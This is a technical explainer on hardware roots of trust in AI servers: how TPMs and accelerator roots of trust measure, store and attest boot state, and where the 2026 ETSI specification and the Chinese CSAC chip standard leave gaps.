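# Hardware roots of trust in AI servers: measuring, storing and reporting the state of host and accelerator

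## What a hardware root of trust records, stores and reports

A hardware root of trust is a small protected component that stores fingerprints of the firmware and software a computer has loaded and reports them, digitally signed, to whoever has to decide whether to trust the machine. It may be a separate chip on the circuit board or a block inside a larger chip. Anyone who relies on it has to assume that it works correctly, because nothing beneath it can check it. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, wrote many of the specifications that these components follow in personal computers, servers, network equipment and small connected devices.

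AI servers, the data-centre machines that train and run large models, are a demanding case because they hold valuable models and private data, and their users often rent them from a cloud company. The Trusted Computing Group, in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), reports that customers no longer accept the cloud operator's word for the state of the hardware and expect continuous remote proof. (The Group promotes the technology, so it has an interest in seeing such demand.) An AI server also needs roots of trust in both the host computer, whose central processors (CPUs) run the operating system, and the accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the model's arithmetic.

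### Why the check has to start in hardware

A person who uses an AI server over a network sees only its answers, which do not reveal whether the machine runs the approved software or a copy that also writes every prompt to somebody else's disk. An altered server program can return the same version number as the approved one. An intruder who controls the operating system also controls the findings of any program that inspects the server program, because the inspecting program reads the machine through the operating system. The operating system depends on firmware, the low-level software in the server's chips that starts the hardware and loads the software that runs next.

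The problem also arises outside AI. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* as an overview for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. It starts with the simple case of two machines that exchange messages, one of which needs to determine whether the other is in its intended state.

Every software check relies on a lower layer, and that chain has to end somewhere. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends ending it in hardware. It argues that software and firmware expose more code to attack and that an attacker can modify both fairly easily, whereas a module that nobody can rewrite gives the checks above it a more reliable basis. It adds that the hardware is a smaller target only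 if it contains little code.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 function. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A *measurement* is a hash of code or configuration that the machine computes before the code runs or the configuration takes effect.

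A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the message was signed with the matching private key and has not changed since. The signature doesn't show who owns the keys. For that, the checker needs a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or company. The signer of the certificate may need a certificate too, so the checker follows a certificate chain. For a chip, the chain usually runs from the chip's own key up to a root key that its manufacturer publishes.

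### Secure boot and measured boot

A server starts in stages. A small piece of built-in code loads the firmware, the firmware loads a boot loader, and the boot loader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each stage can examine the next as data before giving it control.

In *secure boot*, the running stage checks the signature on the next stage and refuses to run it if the check fails. In *measured boot*, it hashes the next stage, records the measurement and starts it, whether or not the code is acceptable. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), the architecture document for the security chip found in most PCs and servers, explains the principle behind measured boot, which is that a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately and leave someone else to judge it.

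Authority over the machine depends on whether the first code to run blocks code without a known measurement or only records what it measures. If it starts only code with a known measurement, the manufacturer keeps authority over everything that runs, whoever wrote it. However, modern servers take firmware and software from many suppliers, and the Trusted Computing Group observes that a manufacturer often cannot know who signed it all. If code runs regardless of its measurement, authority passes to whoever reads the record and knows which measurements are good.

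Secure boot and measured boot also cover each other's weaknesses. Secure boot accepts any properly signed release, including an old one with a vulnerability that the vendor has since fixed, unless someone has revoked it. A measured boot record identifies the exact release, but a hash alone is useless to a reader who has no list of known hashes to compare it with. The Trusted Computing Group therefore describes a hybrid in which the machine records both the code's signer and its hash, so that the reader can recognise the signer immediately and still identify a specific bad release. A server can also use secure boot and measured boot together, blocking unsigned code and recording everything else.

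### The three roots

In measured boot, some part of the machine must take the first measurement, some part must store the measurements, and some part must report them. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) treats each of these as a separate root of trust.

The *root of trust for measurement* runs immediately after a reset and measures the first piece of code that can change. It is the only stage that no earlier stage measures. Ideally it does nothing but take this measurement, but a processor may have to load its microcode and set up its memory controller before it can hash anything, and a user then has to trust those steps as well. The Trusted Computing Group does not standardise which code belongs to the root of trust, because that depends too much on the processor. Manufacturers can fix the code in read-only memory,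 where attackers cannot alter it, but then they cannot repair bugs in it. If they allow updates, they also have to protect the update mechanism.

The *root of trust for storage* holds measurements and secret keys in memory that the rest of the machine cannot freely read or overwrite. Measurements usually go in a platform configuration register (PCR), which can be added to but not overwritten while the machine is running.

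The *root of trust for reporting* signs the stored measurements. It commonly relies on two keys: a long-lived device identity key, which proves which device this is, and an attestation key, which signs the reports and has a certificate that ties it to the device. If the security chip used the attestation key to sign anything the operating system submitted, an intruder could get a genuine signature on false measurements. The Trusted Computing Group's specification therefore requires the chip to refuse to sign with this key any outside message that imitates one of the chip's own reports. In *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), the group announced a revision of the specification that adds attestation keys designed to withstand quantum computers.

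The roots of trust for measurement, storage and reporting can be on different chips. On many servers, the CPU takes the first measurement and a separate chip on the motherboard stores and signs the measurements. Some accelerator chips contain all three roots and derive a new key from each layer of firmware they load.

The Trusted Computing Group defines all three roots of trust as elements that users must trust "because misbehavior is not detectable". Its newer *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) concludes that a root of trust cannot produce meaningful evidence about itself, so its manufacturer has to describe it in a signed statement, an *endorsement*. Trust in the chip therefore depends on trust in its manufacturer. The draft *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) says that part of the trust in any such system comes from design reviews, factory audits and physical security, which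 no report from the machine can replace.

### How a register accumulates measurements

A start-up can produce far more measurements than a small chip has room for, and the chip also has to stop a later stage from erasing what an earlier stage recorded. A single operation, *extend*, solves both problems. It is the only way to write to the register:

new value = H(old value ‖ new measurement)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two numbers end to end into one input. The register returns to a fixed starting value when the machine resets. After that, no command can set it to a value the caller chooses. The register stays the same size however many measurements are added.

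A toy version with small numbers makes the behaviour visible. Replace the hash with

new = (7 × old + m + 3) mod 101

where m is the measurement, "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101, and the register starts at 0. Let the firmware have the measurement 12, the boot loader 40 and the kernel 9. The firmware gives 0 + 12 + 3 = 15. The boot loader gives 105 + 40 + 3 = 148, which leaves 47. The kernel gives 329 + 9 + 3 = 341, which leaves 38.

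| Measurements, in order | Register after each step |
|---|---|
| 12, 40, 9 | 15, 47, 38 |
| 40, 12, 9 | 43, 13, 2 |
| 12, 41, 9 | 15, 48, 45 |

The same pieces in a different order give a final value of 2, and a slightly different boot loader (41 instead of 40) gives 45. Anyone who expects 38 can tell from either result that something has changed.

The toy provides no security, however. Suppose the altered boot loader is running and the register stands at 48. The altered boot loader measures the kernel next, so its author can make it submit any number in place of 9. The author needs an m for which 7 × 48 + m + 3 leaves a remainder of 38, and m = 2 works. The register then reads 38, as it would on a clean machine. Even if the true 9 has already gone in and the register stands at 45, one further extension with 23 brings it back to 38.

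A real one-way hash prevents this. The author of the altered boot loader would have to find an input that makes SHA-256 produce one particular output, and nobody knows a method much better than guessing, which would take about 2^256 attempts. The altered boot loader can still add entries, including false ones, but it cannot remove the entry that the firmware made about it. The design depends on the firmware making that entry before the boot loader starts.

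### From the register to a verifier

The final value alone shows that something differs, but not what. The machine therefore also keeps an event log, a list of the individual measurements with notes on what each one covers. The log can be stored in unprotected memory because checking it against the register reveals any tampering.

In *attestation*, a machine sends signed measurements to another party, the *verifier*, which checks them. The verifier is usually a program and holds *reference values*, the measurements it expects for approved firmware and software. During start-up, the firmware hashes the boot loader and gets 40. It extends the register with this measurement, from 15 to 47, and writes 40 in the log. The kernel's measurement then takes the register to 38. Later, the verifier sends the machine a *nonce*, a random number that the verifier has never used before. The root of trust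 for reporting signs the register value together with the nonce, and the machine returns the signature, the log and the certificates.

The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer, checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is its own. It then recomputes the register value from the log entries 12, 40 and 9 and gets 38, which matches the signed value. Because the values match, it can trust the individual entries, and it compares each one with its reference value. If an intruder had started the altered boot loader and edited the log to show 40, the log would still produce 38, but the signed register would hold 45.

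Without the nonce, an intruder could save a good report on Monday, replace the boot loader on Tuesday and answer every later request with Monday's report, whose signature would still be valid. A fresh nonce in each request makes the old report useless. The IETF's draft on certificate requests, *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), also allows the *relying party*, which acts on the verifier's verdict, to create the nonce or to check it afterwards from a copy in the verifier's result. The Trusted Computing Group mentions a certified time stamp as an alternative, though the need for a trustworthy clock adds a complication.

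Reference values usually come from the component's manufacturer, and a verifier's policy must specify whose values it accepts. In an article, the Trusted Computing Group points out that verification adds nothing to security if nobody withholds anything from a machine that fails. It also warns that in a large AI installation, one faulty signal can lead operators to wrongly reject hardware worth millions, so they need failures that nearly always mean a real defect.

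### Several computers in one server

The description so far has assumed one processor and one chain of stages, but an AI server has many of each. Besides the CPUs and accelerators, it contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer through which operators manage the machine remotely, and network processors that connect it to the rest of the data centre. Each of these runs its own firmware. The Trusted Computing Group cautions against the usual talk of attesting "a platform" because a server contains many independent computing devices, often from different suppliers, each with its own root of trust and its own arrangements for verification.

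A report on the host contains no evidence about the accelerator's firmware. The host's chain starts with code that the CPU executes, and each stage measures what the CPU will execute next. The accelerator starts its firmware on its own processors, where no stage of the host's chain measures it. The host can measure the accelerator's driver, since the driver runs on the CPU. It can also request a firmware version from the accelerator, but altered firmware could return a false one.

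*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers, as one of several possible settings, a host inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) alongside an unverified GPU. A TEE is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the operating system and the machine's operator. The host can reliably issue nonces and log responses, but the arrangement "cannot ensure correct GPU behavior". *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current system that protects both the host and the GPU. The remote party has to check a signed report from the Intel processor on the virtual machine together with a separate report from the NVIDIA GPU.

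One component, which the Trusted Computing Group calls a lead attester, can collect the other components' reports and pass them on in a bundle. According to the group's draft, some components cannot attest at all, and a component stays hidden if it does not respond when the server lists the devices on its internal connections. A complete set of valid reports therefore does not prove that the server contains nothing else.

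### What a measurement cannot show

A signature check confirms who approved a piece of code, and a measurement identifies which code it is, but neither can detect malice or mistakes in it. The Trusted Computing Group's introductory public page, *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, overstates this protection by describing a device that begins to start up only once its root of trust has confirmed that no malicious code is present. In the 2025 framework, the group more accurately describes attestation as establishing that a device runs *known* software without unauthorised modifications.

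A boot loader with a serious security hole still has a stable hash, and the machine passes if that hash is on the approved list. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that most software will always contain bugs and holds that a hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. Vendors can pay for one audit that serves all their customers, or publish the programs they deploy together with a public log that nobody can alter undetected. The log stops an operator from deploying a special build and hiding it afterwards, but it does not guarantee that anyone has read the code.

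The other gap is that measurement at start-up establishes only *load-time* integrity, meaning that the right code was there when it loaded. It does not establish *run-time* integrity, meaning that the code in memory is still the same and still behaves as its developers intended. An attacker could send a correctly measured server program a malformed request, exploit a bug and take control of it in memory. The register would not change, because no stage would have loaded anything new. If the verifier then sent a fresh nonce, it would receive a fresh signature on the old, correct value. The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but not when the measurement was taken.

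Linux can keep measuring files as programs use them, long after start-up. The Trusted Computing Group considers evidence stale as soon as the software it describes changes, and leaves designers to balance how often they collect it against the loss of performance. An unexpected change may go unnoticed until the next collection. Hashing files, however often, does not detect an attack that diverts a running program without changing any file. Control-flow attestation is meant to detect such attacks by recording the path a program takes through its code. Most work on it has concerned small embedded devices. *WarpGuard* (2026) takes a step towards it for programs that run partly on a CPU and partly on a GPU, but is still research.

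## The 2026 ETSI specification and the Chinese standards for AI platforms

The Trusted Computing Group's specifications explain how a root of trust should work, but not whether an AI server must have one. Standards bodies in Europe and China have begun to address that question. In May, ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and computing, published *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) for designers of AI servers in data centres and in smaller installations close to users. In China, a national framework for AI computing platforms took effect in February 2026, and an association's standard for data-centre AI chips took effect in May.

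ETSI describes one root of trust for the host and a separate one for each accelerator, but only in a non-binding annex. The Chinese chip standard sets binding requirements for keys and firmware updates, but not for reporting which firmware a chip has loaded.

### What ETSI makes binding

In an ETSI specification, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Annexes are either normative, which makes them part of the requirements, or informative, which makes them explanatory material that a designer need not follow to conform.

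ETSI's only binding requirement for start-up is that an AI computing platform "shall support and implement a secure boot mechanism". As an example of how to comply, it describes using hardware such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip, to support measurement and remote attestation. A server that checks the signature on every boot stage but keeps no measurements and cannot attest to anything would also comply. The requirement applies to the platform as a whole and does not mention accelerators, so a designer could argue that signature checks on the host are enough.

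The specification builds on ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), a report that contained only recommendations. The report recommended that platforms implement secure boot and be able to work with a security chip, such as a TPM, for measurement and attestation. The 2026 specification requires secure boot but mentions the security chip only in an example under that requirement. Strengthening the attestation recommendation would have been more useful to customers who rent the server, because secure boot gives them no evidence of the server's state.

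The roots of trust appear in Annex B, which is informative and so cannot contain requirements. A draft of March 2026, two months before publication, changed "shall" to "should" throughout the annex. ETSI's change history doesn't include a reason, but the edit may only have brought the wording into line with the annex's informative status. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible, described the specification as a step towards "concrete and actionable security requirements for the platform itself", according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. That description fits the secure boot rule but not the text on roots of trust.

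Some of the binding rules protect a root of trust indirectly. For example, manufacturers must disable external physical interfaces such as JTAG ports, which engineers use to debug chips, before the platform leaves the factory. An intruder with access to a working debug port may be able to read or change a chip's memory directly, regardless of what its boot code has checked.

### A root of trust on each side

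Annex B gives the host and the accelerator matching sets of parts. Each has a *hardware-based root of trust* (HBRT), which should record its own side's measurements in secure storage, protect them from deletion and tampering, and report them to the software above it. The host's HBRT is usually on the motherboard, and the accelerator's is usually in its system on a chip (SoC), the single chip that holds its processors and memory controllers, or on its circuit board. In 2023 ETSI mentioned only the SoC. If the HBRT is a separate chip on the board, an attacker with physical access can reach the wiring that carries data between it and the SoC.

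An HBRT is therefore a root of trust for storage and for reporting. ETSI does not name a part that takes the first measurement. The closest candidate is the *trusted boot module*, which holds the first code to run and should be impossible to alter. The host's is usually inside the CPU and the accelerator's inside the accelerator SoC. For the host, ETSI describes secure boot, in which the other components are verified and started in turn from this code. Annex B lists no connection between either trusted boot module and an HBRT, so it does not explain how the first measurement gets into storage.

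The missing step is in the 2023 report. Annex C of the new specification has a heading for measured boot, but the section only refers to that report, which covers the process in three sentences. The host and each accelerator carry out measured boot independently, each starting from its own trusted boot module and storing its measurements in its own HBRT. Annex D describes or points to sample deployments of most of the mechanisms, but has none for measured boot.

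The 2023 report names the host components to be measured: the BIOS (the motherboard's start-up firmware), a small first-stage boot loader called shim, and the kernel. For the accelerator, it mentions only "the integrity measurement of an AI accelerator" and lists no components. A GPU may run several pieces of firmware on separate internal processors, so two manufacturers could both follow ETSI's text while measuring very different shares of that firmware.

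Each side also has a *hardware unique key*, a secret set once at the factory that identifies the particular machine or chip. It is either a random value from which the device generates other keys or a fixed key that protects other keys. The key can tie an AI model to one accelerator. ETSI recommends that platforms support decryption that works only on a designated chip, so that a company can send its model to a customer's premises without letting the customer copy it to other hardware.

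Annex B does not provide for signing reports with the unique key or a key derived from it, although this would be an obvious further use. The annex numbers the connections between components, which it calls reference points. N6 and N7 connect the unique keys to software inside the trusted execution environments (TEEs) of the host and the accelerator, but no reference point connects a unique key to an HBRT. The annex calls for the HBRT to report but does not specify which key signs the report, or even require a signature. A TPM or a modern GPU has its own method of signing reports.

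N9 and N10 connect the two HBRTs to the *trust measurement module*, which is host software in the same layer as the operating system. The module lets the operating system and applications store further measurements in an HBRT, and it carries out remote attestation with the HBRT. An intruder who controls the operating system may therefore also control the module that carries the reports. This is acceptable only if the HBRT signs each report together with the verifier's nonce, which Annex B does not specify. ETSI treats the reference points as advisory and not testable, and lets manufacturers merge the components that these points connect.

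### How the host checks the accelerator

Annex C also sets out a procedure in which either the host or the accelerator checks the other. The procedure creates a confidential computing environment, with an isolated area on the host, an isolated area on the accelerator and a protected connection between them. This environment is meant to keep out even the administrators of the operating system and of the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines.

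1. An administrator requests a new environment. The platform's management software checks that enough resources are free and that the administrator has permission.
2. A security module inside the host's TEE measures the host side and sets up the isolated area there.
3. The host's module asks its counterpart in the accelerator's TEE to do the same. The accelerator's module measures its own side, creates its isolated area and returns the measurement.
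4. The host's module verifies that measurement, by local attestation (between components of one machine) or remote attestation.
5. If the administrator's security policy calls for encryption, the two modules agree on a shared secret key, for instance by Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The host's module then reports that the environment is ready.

Software modules in the two TEEs produce the measurements in this procedure, and the HBRTs play no part. ETSI does not explain how these measurements relate to the start-up measurements that the HBRTs hold. An accelerator could pass with a correct report on its isolated area even if its boot measurements, held in another register, were never read.

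The check is also one-way. The host's module measures its own side, but no step sends that measurement to the accelerator or to the customer whose data will enter the environment. The customer would need a separate attestation of the host before relying on the host's check of the accelerator. The steps also don't cover a failed check, so the designer has to decide whether a wrong measurement stops the set-up or only produces a warning.

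Step 5 has a subtler gap, because Diffie-Hellman lets two parties create a shared key over an open connection but does not prove to either who the other is. An attacker's device on the connection between the host and the accelerator could pass on the genuine accelerator's report in step 4, which the host would accept, and then carry out its own key exchange with the host in step 5. The host would then encrypt the customer's data with a key the attacker holds. The usual remedy is for the accelerator to include its half of the key exchange in the signed report, so that the host can tell that the chip it has checked also holds the key. ETSI leaves this to the designer and recommends protecting the connection by encryption, isolation or both.

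### China's platform framework and chip standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Security framework for artificial intelligence computing platform* (2025) is a recommended national standard, GB/T 45958-2025, which companies adopt voluntarily. Huawei is listed first among the many organisations that drafted it. The standard sets out security functions for a platform's resource, scheduling and application support layers. Its rules for managing a platform cover identities, cryptography, logs, monitoring, audits, risk and personal information. It also divides responsibility among the providers of the platform, the data, the models and the applications.

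The draft that the committee released for comment in May 2023 set out a framework of security functions, mechanisms, modules and service interfaces, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Information Security Framework*. ETSI's documents follow roughly the same plan. The published standard has chapters on functions, management and responsibilities, but none on modules or interfaces.

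The Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC) sets detailed requirements for accelerators in a separate document, the *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025). The document's drafters include Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, whose products would be assessed against it. Only the mandatory clauses determine whether a chip conforms, but manufacturers can volunteer for tests on the recommended ones.

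CSAC defines a hardware root of trust as a physically protected module or component inside the hardware where the system's chain of trust begins. It resists tampering, generates, stores and processes keys and sensitive data, and provides a verifiable measurement function. This is broader than ETSI's definition of an HBRT because it includes keys and measurement. The term appears in only one of the requirements, which recommends that the chip use its root of trust to generate an identity certificate. No clause requires or recommends that a chip report measurements of its firmware.

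The mandatory clauses include requirements for a unique identifier and secure on-chip key storage. The chip must also check the integrity and origin of firmware updates, reject older versions, and be able to recover damaged firmware from a backup. Its firmware must not contain any high-risk vulnerability that was listed in a public database more than six months earlier.

The unique identifier gives little assurance, because the manufacturer can show that it exists with a document or by having the chip print it on command, and altered software could print the same number. The certificate would be much harder to fake. The examiner requests the chip's certificate chain and verifies it, but CSAC only recommends this feature. Even a valid certificate would identify the chip but not necessarily the firmware running on it.

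The firmware rules have a similar weakness. The mandatory checks apply when somebody installs an update. Checking the firmware at every start and blocking malicious programs from altering the boot firmware while the chip runs are only recommended. In the rollback test, the examiner builds firmware with a lower version number and tries to install it through the update process. Writing old or altered firmware directly into the chip's flash memory would bypass that process. A chip with only the mandatory protections could then start that firmware, and because the chip need not report measurements, no remote verifier would detect it.

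The recommendation on start-up checks is also looser than its test. CSAC allows a chip that finds bad firmware either to stop or to raise an alarm, but the expected test result is that a chip with altered firmware cannot start normally.

| | ETSI specification (whole platform) | CSAC standard (accelerator chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checks at start-up | Required | Recommended |
| Storing and reporting measurements | Informative annex | No clause |
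| Device identity | Unique key, in an informative annex | Identifier required, certificate recommended |
| Debug interfaces | Disabled after manufacture | Must have a way to close them, and must authenticate users |

### Testing for tamper resistance

Annex B sets no test for whether an HBRT protects its measurements "from deletion and tampering". A register that software can extend but not overwrite would satisfy that wording if all attacks came from software, but it might fail against someone with a probe and a few hours of physical access to the server. In 2023 ETSI left out of scope the case in which an attacker takes complete control of a platform by physical means or by deceiving its staff. This exclusion is important for customers who distrust their cloud operator, because the operator has physical access to the server.

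The 2026 specification contains one binding rule about tampering. Its normative Annex A applies provisions from ETSI's security standard for consumer devices to AI platforms, and one of these requires a unique identity built into the hardware for security purposes to resist physical, electrical and software tampering. This rule seems to cover a hardware unique key, but it does not specify the skill or equipment of the attacker whom the key must withstand.

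FIPS 140-3 (2019), the US standard for modules that hold cryptographic keys, does grade physical security, in four levels. Level 1 requires production-grade components. Level 2 requires the module to be tamper-evident, meaning that opening it leaves visible traces, for instance on a seal or coating, but the module need not stop anyone from opening it. Level 3 adds a strong enclosure and circuits that erase the secret keys when somebody opens a cover. At Level 4 the module must detect an attempt to break in from any direction. ETSI's wording would fit a device at any of the four levels.

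Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, laboratories instead score an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access and equipment it needs. A product has to withstand attacks up to a stated score. A *protection profile* lists the threats and requirements for one class of product, and the Trusted Computing Group has written one for the TPMs in PCs. A buyer can therefore ask which attacks a certified TPM withstood in the laboratory, but ETSI's text gives no way to answer the same question about an HBRT.

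CSAC specifies a test for each clause, and some tests involve physical attacks. One covers *side channels*, which are physical traces, such as power consumption, electromagnetic radiation or timing, that an attacker can use to work out a secret key. The examiner reviews the manufacturer's evidence, then records the chip's power use and radiation at least 100,000 times while the chip uses its root key. The manufacturer must supply a precise trigger signal and the position of the relevant circuits, so the examiner starts with information that an outside attacker would have to discover. The chip passes if no key or sensitive information leaks.

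The number of recordings limits what the test can find. Averaging *n* recordings reduces random noise by a factor of √*n*, which is about 316 for 100,000 recordings and 3,160 for ten million. An attacker with ten million recordings could therefore detect a leak one-tenth as strong. Passing the test is evidence that the device resists an attacker with a similar number of recordings, and weaker evidence that it resists one with months of access.

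Another test covers *fault injection*, in which the attacker disturbs the chip's voltage, clock frequency or temperature while it checks its firmware, so that it skips the check. The examiner makes at least 10,000 attempts under the conditions most favourable to the attack, and the chip passes if none of them gets past secure boot. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chip passes 10,000 attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^10,000. When *p* is one in 10,000, the chip passes about 37% of the time, but an attacker who could restart it every ten seconds would get through in about 28 hours on average. After 10,000 failed attempts, the examiner can conclude with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about three in 10,000.

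The side-channel and fault-injection tests are still far more informative than a simple requirement for tamper resistance, because another laboratory could repeat them. CSAC also recommends a TEE on the chip, and the test for it includes attempts to read or alter its memory through the operating system, the hypervisor and physical probes.

All three of these tests belong to recommended clauses, so a chip can conform to the standard without anyone having tried the attacks on it. Two mandatory clauses are the closest to these tests. One requires the chip's cryptographic functions to reach at least the first security level of GM/T 0008-2012, China's test criteria for cryptographic chips, and the manufacturer to produce a certificate from the state's commercial cryptography testing centre. The other requires the examiner to try to read or alter the stored keys without authorisation, but CSAC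 sets no minimum time, equipment or number of attempts for that test.

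## The Trusted Platform Module on the server motherboard

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor with its own memory, keys and set of commands. On most servers, it stores the host's measurements and signs the reports on them. ETSI names the TPM only as an example of how to meet its secure boot rule. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, from March 2026, as the current edition of the specification.

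A TPM records only the measurements that the CPU's firmware sends it and does not inspect the server itself. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) places the root of trust for measurement in a part of the start-up firmware that only the manufacturer may change. This code may measure itself, but that proves little, because an altered version could submit the hash of the genuine one. On some processors, the hardware measures this code instead.

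### What the registers hold

A TPM groups its platform configuration registers (PCRs) in *banks*, one for each hash function. A SHA-1 register holds 20 bytes and a SHA-256 register holds 32, as Microsoft's *TPM Replay* explains. The firmware must extend every measurement into every active bank. If it extends only the SHA-1 bank and leaves the SHA-256 bank at zero, an attacker could later extend the measurements of a clean machine into the SHA-256 bank, and the TPM would sign the resulting values. Chris Fenner, a Google engineer, found this flaw in Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 in 2021.

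The Trusted Computing Group reserves PCRs 0 to 7 for the start-up firmware, which on modern servers follows the UEFI standard. The right-hand column below comes from a Dell server's log in *Measured Boot Attestation*, part of NVIDIA's manual for its data-centre management software.

| PCR | Assigned content | One Dell server's log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First code to run, main firmware, built-in drivers | Firmware version and several blocks of firmware |
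| 1 | Host configuration | Boot order, memory-encryption settings, device table |
| 2 | Other UEFI drivers and applications | 29 drivers |
| 3 | Their configuration and data | An end marker only |
| 4 | Boot manager code and boot attempts | A Dell service program and the boot program |
| 5 | Boot manager configuration, partition table | An end marker and the handover to the operating system |
| 6 | Manufacturer's own use | An end marker only |
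| 7 | Secure boot policy | Secure boot off, lists of accepted and revoked signers, protection against direct memory access by devices off |

Some accelerator cards carry a small driver that the CPU runs during start-up. The host's firmware measures this driver into PCR 2, but not the firmware that runs on the accelerator itself.

PCRs 8 to 15 belong to the operating system, and the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists the Linux components that use each one. On the Dell server, PCR 11 covered the kernel, its command line and its initial file system. According to tpm2-software (2020), a project that maintains open-source TPM tools, PCR 16 is for debugging, and software can reset it to zero with one command. A verifier should therefore ignore PCR 16.

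If the firmware cannot measure one of its own early parts, it must "cap" PCRs 0 to 7 by extending each with a value that signals an error. Without the cap, an intruder who made the measurement fail could fill the untouched registers with values from a healthy machine. Firmware that cannot cap the registers should restart the machine, disable it or block access to the TPM until the next power cycle.

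### Replaying the event log

Each entry in the event log lists a register, the event type, the hash and some data about what the firmware measured. A verifier replays the log by repeating the calculation from the toy example separately for each register.

Unlike the three-entry example, a real log contains entries that the firmware writes for information only and never extends into a register. One of them identifies which of the manufacturer's lists of reference values applies. The verifier has to skip all such entries in its calculation. An intruder could edit them without affecting any register, so they are useful only as hints.

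The log's descriptions need similar caution. When the firmware loads a driver, it extends the register with a hash of the driver's code. The log also gives the driver's location and length, but the register does not protect these, so a verifier has to identify the driver by its hash. Older logs identified some blocks of firmware only by address and length, which made it hard to work out what the firmware had measured. The Trusted Computing Group's 2023 edition added a field for a description.

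The operating system may collect the log before the firmware has taken its last measurements, so the firmware records the late ones in an additional table. A verifier that reads only the main log will compute the wrong value even for a machine that has not been tampered with. The firmware also extends an end marker, called a separator, into its registers before it hands over control, so that later entries cannot be mistaken for the firmware's own.

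### The endorsement key, the attestation key and the quote

The *endorsement key* is a TPM's device identity key. The TPM derives it from a secret seed, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate for it. The key can usually decrypt but not sign. If it signed every report, anyone who collected reports from several services could link them to the same machine. The owner instead creates one or more *attestation keys* inside the TPM to sign the reports.

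The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) describes how a certificate authority can confirm that an attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM, even though the endorsement key cannot sign for it:

1. The machine sends the authority its endorsement key certificate and the public half of the new attestation key.
2. The authority checks the certificate, makes up a secret and encrypts it so that only that endorsement key can open it. It ties the secret to a hash that identifies the attestation key.
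3. The TPM decrypts the secret, but releases it only if the attestation key with that hash is present in the same TPM.
4. The machine returns the secret, and the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

This establishes that the key is in a genuine TPM, but not which server the TPM is in. A compromised server could pass the challenge to a TPM in a clean server and return its genuine answers. The Trusted Computing Group's remedy is a *platform certificate*, in which someone such as the server's manufacturer vouches that a given TPM is attached to a given machine.

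The signed report on the registers is a *quote*. Docs.rs' *TPMS_ATTEST*, a page of programming documentation, lists its seven fields.

| Field | Content | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| magic | A fixed marker | A TPM generated the message internally |
| type | The kind of report | This is a quote, not, say, a statement about a key |
| qualifiedSigner | A hash identifying the signing key and its parent keys | Which key signed |
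| extraData | Data from the caller, here the verifier's nonce | The quote is fresh |
| clockInfo | The TPM's clock and its counts of resets and restarts | Whether the machine has restarted since the last quote |
| firmwareVersion | The version of the TPM's own firmware | Whether the TPM has a known flaw |
| attested | The list of chosen registers and one hash over their values | The state of the machine |

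A verifier has to check these fields as well as the signature. For example, Yubico's *Source code for fido2.attestation.tpm* starts by reading the first four bytes and rejects the message if they are not the expected marker.

The last field holds a single hash because the full set of registers might not fit in the TPM's reply. The machine sends the register values separately, and the verifier hashes them and compares the result with the hash in the quote. If a register changes between the quote and the reading, even an uncompromised machine fails the check, so well-written software reads the registers before and after the quote, or repeats the quote until it matches the reading.

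The verifier must also check which registers the quote covers. An intruder on the Dell server could request a quote of PCRs 3 and 6, which hold only end markers, and would get a valid signature.

### Sealing a model key

A TPM can also *seal* a secret, encrypting it so that the TPM releases it only when the registers hold specified values. For example, a company could encrypt a model on a server's disk with a key K, then seal K to the register values of an approved start-up so that only such a start-up can open the model.

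1. An administrator chooses the registers, say PCRs 0, 4 and 7, and works out the values they will hold after an approved start. A program hashes those values together into a number D, and then computes a policy value P = H(0 ‖ command code ‖ list of registers ‖ D), where 0 is the starting value and the command code stands for "check the registers".
2. The TPM encrypts K under a storage key that never leaves it, binds P to the result so that nobody can swap one policy for another, and returns the package. The server keeps the package on its ordinary disk.
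3. At the next start, the boot program loads the package and asks the TPM to check the registers. The TPM reads its own registers, not values supplied by the program, and computes P again.
4. If the new P equals the one in the package, the TPM releases K. Otherwise it returns an error.

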